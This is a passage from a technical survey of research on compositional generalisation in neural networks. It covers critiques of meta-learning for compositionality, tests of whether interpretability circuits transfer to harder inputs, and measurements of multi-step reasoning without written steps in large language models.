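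In one benchmark episode, five versions of the network scored only about 40%. They often treated a word that means "twice" as if it meant "thrice". The prompt contains only one example with "twice", in which a colour word followed by "thrice twice" produces six colours. Other examples show that "thrice" produces three, so the network had to infer that "twice" doubles them.

### Longer inputs and longer arguments

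Willkomm and colleagues then varied the length of the query while keeping the correct output to at most eight colours:

| Input length | Transformer accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 98.4% |
| 8 tokens | 64.5% |
| 9 tokens | 16.3% |
| 10 tokens or more | below 1% |

Accuracy collapses at nine tokens, just outside the training range, but it already declines between two and eight tokens, within that range. Longer queries might have come with harder grammars, so Willkomm and colleagues repeated the test with the same grammars and examples at every length. Accuracy on queries that apply a function still fell from 92.7% at three tokens to 67.1% at eight.

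Part of the decline comes from the transformer's trouble keeping long sequences in order, even when it only has to translate them word by word and apply no functions. When the query was a list of eight colour words, it scored 98.8% if all the words were the same but 64.0% if there were several different ones.

Accuracy also depends on the length of the arguments. Willkomm and colleagues gave the network a function that swaps the strings on either side of it, with six colour words in total. A program that swaps two strings would treat all these queries alike, but the network was right in 74–78% of cases when one side had a single word and only 36–51% when both sides had more than one.

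The limit on output length is almost absolute. Even when Willkomm and colleagues supplied the first eight colours of a longer answer, the network assigned a probability of at least 0.98 to ending the answer there.

The number of examples in the prompt has a similar effect. When tested with five examples per prompt, a network trained with five scored 71%, while one trained with 25 scored 25%. Adding examples can also lower the score. A network trained with 15 examples scored 88% when given 25, but 41% when given 40. The larger prompts are longer than those in training, so unfamiliar positions may cause some of these errors.

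### New pairings and new rule forms

The transformer does well with some functions it has never practised. Willkomm and colleagues found 19 arrangements of seven colours that were never paired in training with a function of two single words. The transformer scored 95.3% on these new pairings and 95.6% on comparable pairings from training.

This test is weaker than it seems because the 19 arrangements had occurred with functions that accept longer strings, and those functions also accept single words. When the arguments are single words, the two kinds of function look identical in the prompt. The 26 functions in Lake and Baroni's supplement are better evidence because that test excluded equivalent functions. In both tests, however, the network only has to put two colours into a new order that the examples show in full. The circuit that Tang and colleagues found for single functions could do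 this by moving colours by position.

The transformer is much less accurate when a function breaks one of the fixed limits of the training grammars. In the next table, F is the function symbol, and every argument is a single colour word. The examples column shows how often the transformer reproduced the examples in its own prompt.

| Function shown in the prompt | Examples | New queries |
|---|---|---|
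| Familiar form, "dax F" | 100% | 94% |
| Familiar form, "dax F wif" | 100% | 95% |
| Symbol first, "F dax" | 91% | 45% |
| Symbol first, "F dax wif" | 69% | 13% |
| Three arguments, "dax F wif lug" | 100% | 34% |
| Ignores the second argument and repeats the first | 100% | 31% |
| Outputs its only argument once | 38% | 6% |

Some of these results are weak evidence of whether the network can transfer a rule, because it couldn't reproduce the examples. The functions that take three arguments and those that ignore an argument are better tests, because the network reproduced their examples perfectly. It still answered only about a third of the new queries correctly.

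The errors followed familiar patterns. When the function symbol came first, the network usually output one colour per word, as if the symbol were another colour word. The examples in this test clearly had the symbol in the new position too, whereas this is unclear in the similar test by Tang and colleagues. When a function should have output its argument once, the network usually output it twice, which was the fewest times any function did so in training.

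The training data affects these results. A released network trained without human errors scored 66% on the function that ignores its second argument. The transformer of Willkomm and colleagues, which was trained with such errors, scored 31%. Both were far less accurate than on familiar forms.

The limits also apply to colour words. In another test, the prompt implied that one word stood for two colours, such as "blue yellow", but showed that word only in combination with others. The transformer reproduced all 14 examples in 328 of 1,000 episodes, and in all 328 it answered with a single colour when queried with the word alone.

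### When the parts are right and the whole is wrong

The most striking failure involves only familiar forms. Willkomm and colleagues put two functions in the same prompt. One, f, swaps the strings on either side of it, and the other, g, keeps them in order. If a and b stand for colours, "a f b" gives "b a" and "a g b" gives "a b".

In the main test, the examples also show that g applies before f, much as multiplication comes before addition. For instance, "a f b g c" gives "b c a" because g first joins b and c, and f then swaps the result with a. Applying f first would give "b a c".

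The query "a f b g c f d" combines the two functions in a chain of three steps:

1. g joins b and c, which gives "b c".
2. The first f swaps a with "b c", which gives "b c a".
3. The second f swaps "b c a" with d, which gives "d b c a".

Willkomm and colleagues posed the full query and its two parts separately, with the same examples in the prompt:

| Query | Right answer | Transformer accuracy |
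|---|---|---|
| Inner part, "a f b g c" | b c a | 100% |
| Outer part, "b c a f d" | d b c a | 98.8% |
| Whole, "a f b g c f d" | d b c a | 0% |

The test used 5,000 sets of these three queries. The network answered both parts correctly in 98.8% of the sets, but it never answered the whole correctly. When g and f swapped roles and f applied first, it got both parts right every time and the whole right in 2.6% of cases.

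Willkomm and colleagues listed every grammar of the allowed kind that fits the examples, and all of them give the same answer to the query, so ambiguity does not explain the result. The network could also reproduce every example.

In 80.5% of cases, the network output "d c b a", which reverses all four colours. This is the right answer to "a f b f c f d", a query of the same length that the network always gets right. Willkomm and colleagues therefore conclude that length and the number of functions are not enough to explain the error. But success on "a f b f c f d" is weak evidence that the network can carry out three steps, because reversing the whole list in one step gives the same answer. The network may use this shortcut whenever f occurs several times, and fail when a g in the middle should keep two colours in order.

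A released network trained without human errors also scored 0% on the whole query, so imitating human mistakes is not the cause. Its errors differed from the other network's. In 54% of cases, it gave the answer that would be right if f applied before g, and in 36% it grouped the functions in some other wrong way. It seems to fail at determining which function applies to which strings. Both networks nearly always output the right colours in the wrong order.

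If either network had computed "b c a" and then treated it like any other argument of f, it would almost always have answered the whole query correctly. MLC does not require this, because the network answers each query separately and training includes no check that its answers are consistent.

### Which failures the condition predicts

Many of these failures are what Lake and Baroni's condition would lead one to expect. Others occur with lengths and rule forms that were part of the training:

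| Failure | Predicted by the condition? |
|---|---|
| Inputs or outputs longer than eight tokens | Yes |
| One repeat or nine repeats | Yes |
| Four repeats, after training without length four | Yes |
| Function symbol first, three arguments or an ignored argument | Yes |
| Falling accuracy between two and eight input tokens | No |
| Lower accuracy when both arguments are long | No |
| Different accuracy for different colours | No |
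| Parts right, whole wrong | No |

Willkomm and colleagues also say the condition does not cover the contrast between new pairings and new rule forms. The condition does predict the failures on new forms, but it can't explain why networks succeed on new pairings, because it does not specify which departures from training a network can tolerate.

How much the lower half of the table counts against Lake and Baroni depends on what it means for an episode to resemble the training episodes. The two-rule query is within the training range, but such queries must have been rare. One in eight functions takes two strings of any length. About 30% of these two-argument functions swap their arguments and another 30% keep them in order, in both cases without repeating either. The functions f and g therefore each make up about 3.75% of all functions. Only about 0.8% of grammars with three functions should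 contain both, and queries that chain them in this way are rarer still.

Rarity alone does not make the network fail. Functions that refer to their arguments five to eight times made up only about 6% of those in training, and the transformer scored above 93% on them. A defender of MLC could still say that the network had too little practice with rare combinations of functions, which may be harder than rare functions, as the coverage principle would predict. But if the requirement of enough practice excludes every rare combination, we can conclude little about new combinations, which systematic generalisation is supposed to handle.

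### Human performance and more practice

Lake and Baroni claimed that their network was as systematic as people, who also make mistakes. The two critiques show that the networks do not apply their rules systematically, but no one has tested whether people would do better on the same queries. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people who had seen functions for three and five repeats would have no trouble with four. Willkomm and colleagues accept that their results do not refute the comparison with humans.

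For Goodale and Mascarenhas, even a perfect match with human behaviour would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose challenge was not about behaviour alone.

Another possible reply is that the networks need different practice. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that networks often fail at a skill because their training neither rewards it nor gives them a chance to practise it. On this view, training on more chains of functions would fix the two-rule failure. Willkomm and colleagues object that the network would then have practised one more structure but still couldn't derive new ones.

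Willkomm and colleagues propose testing the two views by training a network on a wider range of chains, but they have not run the test. If practice teaches a general skill, the network should also handle chains it has not practised; otherwise, it should fail on them. The researchers cite a related result from a visual task, in which removing two-step combinations from training reduced accuracy on three-step combinations from 87% to 21%.

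Lake's later position is more cautious than the 2023 claim. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues still cite MLC as evidence that networks can learn to combine familiar parts. They accept that a gap between networks and people remains, though they consider it smaller than ever, and call for more diagnostic tests and research into the mechanisms. Their article came out before both 2026 critiques, and Lake does not seem to have published a direct reply to either.

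No one has yet traced a circuit for the two-rule failure. The circuit Tang and colleagues found covers only one function, and the critiques tested only the networks' outputs. So we don't know whether the network groups the functions wrongly from the start, never forms the intermediate string "b c a", or forms it and then loses it when a mechanism reverses the whole list.

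## Whether the same circuit serves harder inputs

Tang and colleagues traced their circuit on questions that apply one function, and Prakash and colleagues traced theirs on lists of exactly seven boxes. Researchers have traced most circuits on similarly uniform prompts. If such a circuit does not explain what the model does with longer or more complex prompts, the mechanism may break on them, or the researchers may have tested too narrow a range of prompts and missed parts that the model uses only on harder inputs.

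### Keeping only the circuit

To test a circuit on harder inputs, researchers find it on simple prompts, run the model on harder ones with everything outside the circuit ablated, and measure how much of the model's behaviour survives. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common measure called faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

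Here m is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, C is the circuit alone, G is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If m is 5 for the whole model, −3 with everything ablated and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is (3 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 6/8 = 0.75. It can exceed 1 when the parts outside the circuit lower m.

The circuits in this study consist of connections between components. A gradient-based method estimates how much each connection contributes to the answer, averages the estimates over 600 prompts, and keeps the top 5% of connections.

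If a circuit found on easier prompts scores low on harder ones, that might only mean that no circuit of its size explains the harder prompts well. Rai and colleagues therefore also found a circuit on the harder prompts and scored both circuits on the same test prompts. They counted a transfer as failed if the first circuit scored lower than the second by more than sampling variation in the test prompts would explain. They compared 136 pairs of prompt sets across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's prompts, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did.

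### Later positions and longer lists

Rai and colleagues tested binding with box prompts like those of Prakash and colleagues. Using lists of eight objects, they found a separate circuit for each position of the queried object. For questions about each of the other positions, the table compares the faithfulness of the position 1 circuit with that of the circuit found for that position.

| Position asked about | Qwen2.5-7B, circuit for position 1 | Qwen2.5-7B, own circuit | Llama 3.1 8B, circuit for position 1 | Llama 3.1 8B, own circuit |
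|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

The circuit for position 1 generally fits later positions worse the further away they are, and in both models the largest drop comes at the end of the list. Qwen's circuit for position 8 also works at position 1, where it scores 1.22. Llama's circuit for position 8 scores 0.79 at position 1, well below the 0.97 of the position 1 circuit, so neither of Llama's two circuits fully works at the other's position.

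The full Qwen model answered 96.2% of questions about position 1 correctly and 99.2% of those about position 7, and the full Llama model answered 99.8% and 96.8%. The circuit for position 1 therefore transfers poorly because it leaves out connections that the models use, not because a mechanism breaks down.

We would expect this if models combine several retrieval mechanisms whose influence depends on the position in the list, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found. This explanation also fits the results of Rai and colleagues, who automatically grouped Qwen's prompts by which connections mattered for each one. One group contained only questions about position 1, another contained almost only questions about position 8, and the middle positions were spread over the remaining groups.

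Other changes to the prompts gave mixed results. Each cell in the next table shows the faithfulness of the transferred circuit, followed in brackets by the faithfulness of the circuit found on the test prompts.

| Change from A to B | Model | Circuit from A, tested on B | Circuit from B, tested on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects to eight | Qwen | 0.68 (1.06) | 1.98 (1.11) |
| Two objects to eight | Llama | 0.79 (0.92) | 0.87 (0.65) |
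| Commas between facts to full stops | Qwen | 1.07 (0.45) | 0.53 (1.10) |
| Commas between facts to full stops | Llama | 0.79 (0.70) | 0.47 (0.65) |
| Boxes with letters to boxes with colours | Llama | 0.73 (0.83) | 0.68 (0.65) |
| Choosing among two people to three | Llama | 0.57 (0.98) | 0.98 (0.90) |
| Adding two numbers to adding three | Llama | 0.90 (0.90) | 0.93 (0.93) |

Circuits found on harder prompts tend to transfer to simpler prompts better than circuits found on simpler prompts transfer to harder ones. The mechanism for eight objects may contain the one for two objects plus some extra parts, or the two may be different mechanisms that share some parts. Transfer scores alone are not enough to tell which is true.

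The closest test of a change of symbols uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". When the names were replaced with "Person X" and "Person Y", all three models still answered at least 99.8% of the prompts correctly, but the circuit for names did not transfer to the labels, nor the circuit for labels to the names, in any of them. In GPT-2, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on the labels, while the labels' own circuit scored 0.83. A program that tracks roles would treat "Mary" and "Person X" alike. But a label has two tokens and a name has one, so the circuits may differ only in how they read the names and labels, not in how they choose the answer.

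### How much of the difference is noise

The count of 93 pairs with some failure overstates the problem. Two of five pairs count as one-way, even though no circuit falls short by more than 0.03. Qwen's circuit for position 8 counts as failing on position 4 because it scores 0.92 there, while position 4's own circuit scores 0.98. The failure threshold also accounts for chance in the test prompts but not in finding the circuit. Some of the circuits are poor. The one that Rai and colleagues found on three-object lists in Qwen scored only 0.41 on such lists, while the circuit from two-object lists scored 0.82 on them.

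Circuits with different connections can also do the same thing. Llama's circuits for adding two and three numbers work equally well on each other's prompts, even though they share only 36% of their combined connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again. The model must then produce the target. The researchers kept the task the same but drew the words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to very common in the training text, or from a mixture of the bands. They extracted a circuit three separate times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave them 75 circuits.

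In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for different conditions share only 37% of their connections on average. But two circuits for the same condition share only 39%, so most of the difference comes from the extraction itself rather than from specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues then started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found for only one. In this model, the additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others, so connections found only for rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

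Patching supports the same conclusion. In the four larger models, Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. The model then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, practically as often as when both prompts came from the same band. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and the tests did find two mechanisms in these models.

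One-way transfer also occurred in the copying task. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but those for more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. Rai and colleagues gave all circuits the same size, so circuit size doesn't directly explain their result. Still, the copying task shows that one-way transfer is weak evidence for two mechanisms.

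The copying study doesn't show whether the same mechanism handles both two objects and eight. Every prompt had the same structure, and rare words were hardly harder for the four larger models, which got at least 92.9% right in every frequency band.

When scoring a circuit, many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, including those the circuit leaves out. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit that seems to transfer well to harder inputs under this looser test may therefore depend on connections outside the circuit.

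Finding the circuit on a wide mixture of prompts doesn't solve the problem either. In Llama, Rai and colleagues' circuit for addition scored −0.17 on binding, and their circuit for binding scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding, and 98% of its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits. A circuit that scores well across varied prompts may therefore contain several mechanisms.

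### Heads that only look right

A transfer test is of little use if the circuit contains the wrong heads to begin with. Researchers often pick heads by where they attend, and in a binding task the obvious candidates are heads that attend to the right answer. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this choice in three models with about a billion active parameters each. The prompts name two people and the cities they live in, then ask where one of them lives. Xu removed the five heads with the strongest preference for the right city and compared the effect with that of removing other heads:

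| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 49.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
| Five that attend to the right city | +37.4 points | −26.6 points | −9.2 points |
| Previous-token heads | −5.8 points | −32.0 points | −37.6 points |
| Induction heads | −13.8 points | −17.6 points | about −6 points |
| Random heads in the same layers as the five | −7.6 points | +6.0 points | about −6 points |

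In OLMoE, the five heads mattered little more than random ones, while the previous-token heads mattered a great deal. The comparison is slightly uneven because this model has eight previous-token heads. Still, it makes sense that attention to the right city is a poor guide to which heads matter, because it favours heads that could read out the answer and misses heads that prepare the information at earlier tokens.

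In Pythia, removing any one of the five heads raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points. These heads attended to the wrong city almost as much as to the right one, and four of them attended mainly to the first token. When Xu excluded such first-token heads and chose five others, removing those lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. In OLMo, heads chosen the same way had almost no effect.

### A subnetwork that does better than the model

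Pythia's rise from 49.0% to 86.4% shows that a model can contain a working mechanism that its other parts override. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, looked for a similar effect on new combinations. They trained small transformers from scratch to translate English into Japanese or to turn English sentences into logical forms. In training, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". The test sentences attached such phrases to indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or to subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

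Kumon and Yanaka then trained a mask that keeps some of the network's weights unchanged and sets the others to zero. They trained the mask on some of the new sentences and tested the resulting subnetwork on the rest. The mask kept roughly 50–70% of the weights in most layers.

| Task and new position of the phrase | Whole network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
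| Logical form, indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Translation, subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical form, subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

The whole network scored over 99% on sentences like those in training. The subnetwork's much better results on new sentences suggest that the network had learned more than its answers show. However, the mask was trained on the new kind of sentence, and choosing among so many weights is itself a way of learning. Training the mask may therefore have partly created the subnetwork's mechanism instead of finding one that was already there.

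High accuracy also did not mean that the subnetwork followed the grammatical rule. Kumon and Yanaka edited the activations in every layer so that no linear classifier could recover certain grammatical information from them. When they erased all information about where phrases begin and end, accuracy fell almost to zero. When they erased only information about phrases attached to indirect objects, the subnetwork still got many indirect-object sentences right. A mechanism that relied on the rule should have failed on all these sentences, so Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetwork's solution is partly non-compositional. In translation, the non-compositional part appeared early in training and stayed about the same after epoch 200 of 500, while the subnetwork's overall accuracy kept rising.

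Erasing information about phrases attached to direct objects made the subnetwork more accurate on phrases attached to subjects, especially at producing logical forms. The subnetwork had apparently tied such phrases too closely to their position in training, as a brittle mechanism would. Adding training sentences in which relative clauses described both direct and indirect objects improved the whole network's accuracy on indirect objects by about 40%. Most of this gain disappeared when Kumon and Yanaka erased the relevant grammatical information.

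### Telling a brittle mechanism from a narrow measurement

Researchers can help distinguish the explanations by checking, on the harder inputs, whether the model still answers correctly and whether the circuit from simple inputs, run alone, gives the same answers as the model.

| | The circuit gives the model's answers | The circuit gives other answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model is still right | The mechanism carries over | The measurement was too narrow, or the model has a second mechanism |
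| The model is often wrong | The mechanism is brittle | Other parts interfere, or the model has switched to another mechanism |

The results on binding belong in the top row, because Qwen and Llama correctly answer nearly all questions about eight objects. Rai and colleagues excluded tasks that a model does badly, since a circuit is supposed to explain something the model can do. This rule is sensible for finding circuits, but it means their tests cannot explain why models fail.

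Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, included inputs on which the model does badly. Sun ranked the connections in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 by their importance for adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, and compared the rankings across all 64 combinations of lengths. Problems with a longer first number grouped separately from those with a longer second number. Accuracy also differed between a combination of lengths and its reverse, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, although the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum.

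A mechanism that depends on the order of the numbers would explain both findings. But Sun compared only which connections matter, and the copying circuits show that differences in connections can mean very little. Sun also accepts that different circuits may carry out the same algorithm. A stronger test would isolate the circuit for one order, run it on problems in the other order, and check whether it makes the same mistakes as the whole model.

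Faithfulness, as Rai and colleagues define it, is a poor measure for this purpose because the formula divides by a number close to zero when a model does hardly better than its ablated version. Qwen got only 57% right with two coloured boxes, and the circuit for lettered boxes received a meaningless score of 2.49 on that task. Comparing the actual wrong answers avoids this problem.

Patching between easy and hard prompts could then locate the fault. Suppose a model handles lists of ten objects well but often fails on the tenth object in a list of twenty. A researcher could copy the order label for "tenth" from a run on a short list into a run on the long one. If the model now picks the tenth object, it can still use the label, and the fault lies in how it forms the label in a long list. If it picks a neighbouring object, the fault is more likely in the labels stored at the objects or in the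 step that matches the copied label to them.

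## Composition in large language models, with and without written steps

Most of the circuits described so far come from small networks, or from larger models answering very simple prompts. Large language models, by contrast, are trained on so much data that they may have stored the answer to a question that seems to need two steps. They can also write down intermediate results before they answer.

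### Two routes to the same answer

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models questions of the form g(f(x)). For the film *Cape Fear*, f gives the director, Martin Scorsese, and g gives the director's birth year, 1942. The 18 tasks also included translating a word's antonym into Spanish and adding 10 to a number before doubling it. Each prompt showed ten inputs with their final answers but didn't name the functions, so the model also had to work out the task.

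The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it can do each step separately. For Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, it ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick also compared pairs of models on four of the tasks:

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
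| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini, which also reasons before answering | 49% | 18% |

Larger models did better, but Llama 3 stopped improving between 70 and 405 billion parameters. The gap was much smaller for the 70-billion-parameter model when the prompt named the operations, as in "Add 100, multiply by 2". Part of the model's trouble was therefore inferring the task from examples.

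To see whether a model computes f(x) on the way to g(f(x)), Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to vectors from earlier layers to rank every token in the vocabulary. They scored each intermediate result as 1 divided by its best rank, so tenth place scores 0.1. In 82% of the questions that the 3-billion-parameter Llama answered correctly, the intermediate result scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The antonym usually appeared before its Spanish translation, but the film's director almost never appeared before the director's birth year.

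The choice of route was related to how the model represents the task. The model has an input vector e(x) for each word or title x, and an output vector u(y) for each answer y. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted a single vector t such that

e(x) + t ≈ u(g(f(x)))

for as many x as possible. The better this worked on further examples, the weaker the trace of the intermediate result (r² = 0.65, with similar values in four other models). When one fixed shift leads most of the way from films to birth years, the model seems to skip the director.

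This correlation comes from only 12 tasks, three of which are the antonym task in different languages, and it fell to 0.30 with another method of reading the vectors. A missing trace is also weak evidence that the model skips a step, because the logit lens detects only the first token of a name, and only in the form the output layer uses. Patching gives some independent support. Khandelwal and Pavlick copied vectors from prompts for German antonyms into prompts for Spanish antonyms. This made the Spanish translation of the German prompt's answer somewhat more likely, although that word is not the correct answer to either prompt, so the copied vectors must have carried the antonym.

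The trace of f(x) is a poor predictor of whether the answer will be right. It was often present when the model answered wrongly, so many errors arise after the first step. But the two routes should differ on new combinations. A model that computes a film's director can then apply any function it has for people, while a stored shift from films to directors' birth years can't help it find the director's birthplace. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect this difference but did not test it. A fair test would also have to rule out answers learned directly in training. Yang, Kassner and colleagues did this in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by excluding questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

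### Combining the prompt with stored knowledge

In those tasks, the facts come from the model's weights. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) combines stored facts with facts given in the prompt. Its benchmark, Generalized Associative Recall, has questions such as "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of". To answer "animal", the model has to find in the prompt that Mary has a dog and recall that a dog is an animal.

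A harder question assigns the biro to Frida Kahlo and the telephone to Meryl Streep, then asks for the use of the object that the artist does *not* have. GPT-4 averaged 71.5% over all 384 tasks but scored below 40% on negated questions of this kind. Ni and colleagues reported gaps of 43% for Vicuna-7B, 50% for Llama 3 70B and 43% for GPT-4 between the component tasks and the hardest combinations. Increasing scale raised these older models' scores but did not close the gap.

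Ni and colleagues then looked for circuits in Vicuna-33B, using gradients to estimate the effects of patching. In one version of the task, the model judges whether a statement about the prompt is true, such as the claim that Lisa has the car. Two heads respond when the pair in the statement matches a pair in the prompt, and two others respond when it doesn't. These heads write a "true" or "false" signal into the residual stream, and a later MLP turns it into "Yes" or "No". The "true" heads also help when the model completes a sentence. They respond to the worked example at the start of the prompt, and other heads carry that signal forward to guide attention in the new question.

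Interfering with these heads changed performance significantly, and Ni and colleagues found such heads important in several models. The model therefore reuses these heads across different relations, much as Llama reuses its heads for abstract roles. But the circuits come from eight tasks that Vicuna-33B does well, and they do not explain why it fails on the hardest combinations.

### What current models do without written steps

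GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models combine more facts in a single pass. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
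| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Looking facts up in the prompt was easier than recalling them. When Greenblatt supplied a table for each step and repeated the tables and the question, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-step and three-step questions and over 75% of the four-step ones.

According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used no written steps and correctly answered all 1,000 questions in a lookup test with chains of up to ten steps, while GPT-5.5 answered 63%. The open models that Jin and colleagues tested in 2026 managed fewer than four lines, though the two tests may differ in format. GPT-6 Astra can also infer rules without written steps. It scored 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a few examples demonstrate a rule for changing a grid, while GPT-5.5 scored 1%.

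A single pass still has limits. Astra solved 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles in the same study. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, made a chain of facts longer by adding steps at the front. The basic question takes the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named, counts the letters in the surname, and asks for the element with that atomic number. The longer versions describe Belgrade indirectly:

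| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani wrote the questions by hand and ran each one 20 or 50 times, so the percentages are rough, but the decline is still clear. Most people would find Einstein's birthplace the easiest step to look up.

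Subramani takes Astra to be a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once, and suggests that looping makes long chains of unwritten reasoning much easier. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, treats reports about the architecture as rumours. If Astra does loop, this could help with a known problem in ordinary transformers. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, point out that a model may store a fact in its early layers, which have already run by the time a later layer works out which fact is needed. Looping runs the early layers again, so the model has another opportunity to retrieve the fact. None of these studies looked at Astra's activations, so its mechanism is unknown.

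### What a written step changes

Writing an intermediate result also sends it back to the first layer. To answer the program "K = apple, B = K, D = B, print(D)" immediately, a model has to complete all three lookups in one pass through its layers. If it can write intermediate steps first, it can output "B", then "K", then "apple". Each of these tokens needs only one lookup from a token already in the context, and the model can use all its layers again each time, so the chain's length no longer has to fit within the network's depth.

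A written token is also exact. An internal vector may represent B only faintly, mixed with traces of other variables, but once the model outputs "B", the next pass receives the ordinary input vector for B. The transformer that Smolensky and colleagues built by hand does something similar when it keeps the largest entry in a register and deletes the rest. Similarly, once a model writes "Martin Scorsese", its early layers can retrieve his stored birth year just as they would for a question about him.

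Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to measure how much sequential computation a model can do without passing through something readable, such as a written token. Filler tokens, which carry no results, don't increase this depth in an ordinary transformer, because every position has the same number of layers, but they do allow more parallel computation. In Greenblatt's test, appending the numbers from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. A model answering without written steps can therefore fail for reasons other than having too few layers.

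The number of reasoning steps a model can take within a single pass still matters when it writes its steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that takes two steps per written result could reason twice as deep in a text of the same length. But the second step is hard to learn. In that study's tests on birth years, every model scored at least 99.1% when one step was enough. When the question required a second step through another person, only the transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of other text.

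Each written step can introduce an error. If a model gets every step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a chain of 50 steps without error only about 61% of the time. Checking and correcting earlier steps can improve on this, but only if the model detects the error.

### When separate steps recombine

A model that has learned each step must also put the steps in the right order. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) studied this with chains of letters, where each letter's value depends on the one before. If B is A + 1 and C is B + 2, then A = 100 gives B = 101 and C = 103. They trained small transformers only on short pieces of these chains, mixed with unrelated letters, then tested whether the models could write out complete chains of 5, 10 or 15 letters.

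Without an example in the prompt, the networks almost never wrote the right letters in the right order. When Yin and Wang supplied the correct chain up to some letter, the networks gave that letter's value with near-perfect accuracy, so they had learned the individual steps but could not put them in order. Adding one example of a complete chain, with different numbers, raised accuracy sharply, but further examples either did not help or lowered it.

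The pieces in training also had to be at least about 0.3 times as long as the full chain, for instance three letters out of ten, and the network needed at least two layers with two heads each. Yin and Wang found that induction heads copy the order of the letters from the example, while other attention finds the preceding letter's value. Together, these two simple operations produce chains that never occurred in training. But the prompt supplies the order, so the experiment shows that written steps help a network carry out a new combination, without showing that it can find the combination by itself.

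The two-rule failure that Willkomm and colleagues found shows the same division. Their network nearly always answered both parts of the query correctly, so software that took the network's answer to the inner part and inserted it into the outer part would get the whole query right about as often. The software would need the order in which the functions apply, which is the information the network failed to use.

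### Several tasks in one prompt

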